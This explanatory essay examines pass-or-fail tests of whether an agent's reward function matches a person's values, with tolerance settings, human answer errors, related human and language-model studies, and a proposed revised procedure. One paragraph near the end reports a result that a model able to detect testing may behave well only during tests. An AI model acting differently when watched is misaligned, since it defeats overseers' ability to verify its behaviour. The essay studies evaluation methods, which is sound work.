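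Brown and colleagues first simulated people with randomly drawn reward functions. They built tests from 10, 25, 50 or 100 answers, with tolerances from 0 to 5, and measured how often each test correctly classified a candidate reward function as aligned or misaligned. The best tests reached 100% accuracy, and one of these kept only six of its 100 questions. Using more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

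The 100% figure is the best result from about 2,000 combinations of simulated person, number of answers and tolerance. It also depends on a convenient definition of alignment, which required a candidate to agree with the simulated person on every question with a large enough gap, out of more than 1,000 from the same algorithm. The short tests were therefore checked against a much longer test of the same kind, and nobody calculated how much value each candidate would lose in every state.

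In a pilot with real human answers, accuracy peaked at 72% when ε was near 1.0. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned candidates, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

Accuracy rose with ε at first because low tolerances keep questions that people often get wrong. Suppose the person on the island is shown the dry route that is 45 cells longer and picks the wet route by mistake. This answer draws a new line through the wedge and leaves the person's own reward function on the wrong side, so an agent with exactly their values would fail. Removing redundant questions makes this worse, because the mistaken answer implies that water is less bad than 45 ordinary cells, which makes the correct answer about 80 cells redundant. The program then drops the correct answer and keeps the mistake. A tolerance of 10 points would usually have removed the 45-cell question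 beforehand.

Once ε reached about 1.0, most aligned candidates in the pilot passed. Raising ε further removed questions that had caught misaligned candidates, and false passes increased faster than false fails fell. A tester who thinks a false pass is much worse than a false fail should therefore not choose the tolerance by accuracy alone.

Aligned agents can fail for reasons other than mistakes, since many of the questions compare two poor paths. An agent that always chooses well would take neither path, but it may still rank them differently from the person. When Brown and colleagues added randomly generated questions, answered by the estimated reward function, the test became so strict that almost no candidate passed.

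The best tolerance in the pilot may also have been too small given the errors in subjects' answers. Bıyık and colleagues' standard model of human choice is the usual formula with β fixed at 1. If this model describes the pilot's subjects, the smallest usable tolerance at a 5% error rate was nearly 3 points.

The pilot had modest aims, and its 72% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the procedure would work for other people. The subjects were the researchers themselves. To decide whether a candidate was truly aligned, they looked at the best path under its reward function and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They call this method "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely gets into, which the definition of ε-value alignment also covers. They also chose the best tolerance using the same candidates that they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflated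 the result. However, some of the 28% of apparent errors may be mistakes in judging the candidates rather than faults in the test.

### Six questions and one mistake

An agent fails this kind of test if it disagrees with a single answer. Suppose six questions remain after filtering, and each of the person's answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A perfectly aligned agent passes only if all six answers are right, which has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. In the other 47% of cases, every perfectly aligned agent fails the test.

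The tester could let agents miss a question or two, or could ask the person each question several times and use the majority answer. The table compares these remedies for a perfectly aligned agent and for one that is truly wrong on one of the six questions.

| Rule for passing | Answers needed from the person | Perfectly aligned agent passes | Agent wrong on one question passes |
|---|---|---|---|
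| All six, one answer each | 6 | 53% | 6% |
| At least five of six, one answer each | 6 | 89% | 62% |
| At least four of six, one answer each | 6 | 98% | 93% |
| All six, majority of three answers | 18 | 84% | 2% |
| All six, majority of five answers | 30 | 95% | 1% |

With a lower pass mark, most aligned agents pass, but so do most agents with one real fault. Once the redundant questions are removed, each remaining question tests a different edge of the wedge, so the others are unlikely to catch an agent that gets it wrong. Asking the person again takes more of their time but reduces both kinds of error. It does not help with systematic shifts.

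The original procedure throws away much of this information. The algorithm in the first step sometimes repeats a question, because its model allows for human error, and the second step removes the repeats. If the person gave the same answer each time, the tester loses evidence that the answer is reliable. If they gave opposite answers, the third step removes whichever one conflicts with the estimated reward function, so the finished test doesn't show that the person was inconsistent.

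### Later tests with people and language models

A test can also score an agent instead of passing or failing it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's preferences between recordings with those implied by a reward function. When there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs on which the two sets of preferences agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. Agreement on five pairs out of six gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, whereas Brown and colleagues' test would record only a fail.

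In one study, 11 specialists in reinforcement learning chose the reward function that led to better performance 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. However, the preferences they were trying to match came from the game's own measure of success, not from a person. The researchers ranked the recordings by that measure and described this as an expert's ranking.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgments. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar lander. Another 11 specialists saw 15 of the pairs and adjusted eight reward weights to match the researcher's preferences. Agents trained with the resulting weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the specialists had seen the coefficient and 20% if they had not. The size of this difference is very uncertain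 because one group had six people and the other had five.

Another result in the same paper, a theoretical one, matters more for noisy answers. When the coefficient is used to train a reward function, random mistakes do not change which reward function is best in the long run, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. A score can therefore rank agents correctly using answers that are too noisy for an all-or-nothing test. But the tester still has to decide what score is good enough, and a high average can hide a serious fault.

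Studies with more participants have mostly measured something else. In a driving experiment for *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the researchers told people to express consistent preferences, so the results can't show how much ordinary inconsistency matters. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested a questionnaire on 601 people, who saw systems such as a self-driving car and a travel chatbot and rated how well each seemed to share their values. Such ratings could provide an outside check on a test's verdicts, but people who watch a short video see no more of the rare situations than Brown and colleagues did in their pilot.

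*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes the closest thing to a formal pass-or-fail test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. The paper recommends at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The tester leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator agrees more closely with the others. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators.

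"Well enough" includes an allowance, ε, of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is than a person and doesn't account for how much value a mistake would lose. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed. The exception was a set of comparisons between chatbot conversations, where each item had only about two annotators, so excluding one left little to compare the model with.

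This test suits imperfect human answers better than an all-or-nothing rule, because it requires a model to match people only about as well as they match one another. But it covers only how a model labels things, and a model that recognises a dishonest reply may still write one. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) looks at what models write. In that study, people gave 3,060 ratings of the values expressed in models' responses, and an AI labeller's judgments tracked theirs. The instructions told them to ignore whether they agreed with the response, so the ratings validate the labeller but do not show whether anyone got the response they wanted.

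It is also less safe to assume that an agent's answers reveal how it will act when the agent is a language model. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model can detect that it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite test cannot show whether the model is aligned or behaves well only during tests.

### A proposal for a revised procedure

The following proposed procedure changes Brown and colleagues' method so that the tolerance depends on how reliable the person's answers are. Separate studies give some support to its parts, but the whole procedure is untested.

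1. Fix a unit, such as one ordinary cell, one dollar or one minute of delay, and call it one point. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all of a person's predicted choices the same, so neither β nor ε has a definite meaning until the tester has fixed a unit.
2. Collect about 50 comparisons, with "about equal" and "no opinion" as possible answers. Add 15 to 20 repeated questions, well separated and with the options in swapped positions, and mix in unrelated questions so that people cannot easily steer what comes next.
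3. Estimate the weights and β together, using every repeat.
4. Set ε from β, before looking at how any agent performs.
5. Choose test questions with estimated gaps just above ε, and ask the person each one five more times over several sessions. Use the majority answer, and record three-to-two splits as undecided.
6. Build a second test from answers in another response format, and report each agent's result on both.

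For the third step, the tester can also check β with questions about a reward function given to the person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* did this in a study of seven people, using 20 practice comparisons to estimate each person's β. In its simulations, setting β too high did far more harm than setting it too low, because too high a β makes the algorithm treat a slip as strong evidence about what the person wants. If the plausible range for β is 0.2 to 0.3, the tester should use 0.2, which also gives a larger tolerance.

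The fourth step needs a stricter standard than the one used to find the smallest usable tolerance for a single question. If each of six answers is right 95% of the time, a perfectly aligned agent passes the whole test only 74% of the time. For the agent to pass 95% of the time, each answer has to be right about 99.1% of the time. Under the formula with β, this requires a gap of 4.8/β with single answers and 2.2/β with the majority of five. When β is 0.2 per point, ε has to be at least 24 points with single answers and 11 with the majority of five.

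If 11 points is more than the person is willing to lose, the tester needs more answers to each question or a clearer way of asking. The acceptable loss is a judgment about the task, and poor data do not justify raising it.

The estimated gaps in the fifth step will also contain errors. Brown and colleagues describe a more careful filter, which keeps a question only if its gap is very likely to exceed ε. The filter made little difference in their experiments, but it may matter more when the tester picks questions with gaps close to ε. Keeping a few redundant questions also helps, because if an agent fails one question but passes a stricter one about the same trade-off, the recorded answer to one of them is probably wrong.

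A first trial could avoid the pilot's main weaknesses by giving outside participants a reward function to apply, as in the delivery-van experiments. The researchers could then calculate exactly how much each agent loses in every state, including the rare ones, and count the false passes and false fails. A second trial would have to ask people about their own values.

The sixth step matters most when the two formats disagree. Suppose a person's comparisons imply that one water cell is as bad as 50 ordinary cells, but their direct answers about the longest acceptable detour imply 90. With a tolerance of 11 points, a test built from the comparisons passes agents whose figure is between 39 and 61, and a test built from the direct answers passes agents whose figure is between 79 and 101.

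| Ordinary cells that the agent treats as equal to one water cell | Test built from comparisons | Test built from stated detours |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Pass | Fail |
| 70 | Fail | Fail |
| 90 | Fail | Pass |

No agent can pass both tests. If the tester had averaged the two figures, the agent at 70 would have looked perfectly aligned, even though it fails both tests. Raising the tolerance to 25 points would let agents between 65 and 75 pass both, but the tester should do this only if the person can accept losing up to 25 points at a crossing. Otherwise, the tester should report the two results separately and ask the person about routes between 50 and 90 cells longer, where their answers conflict.
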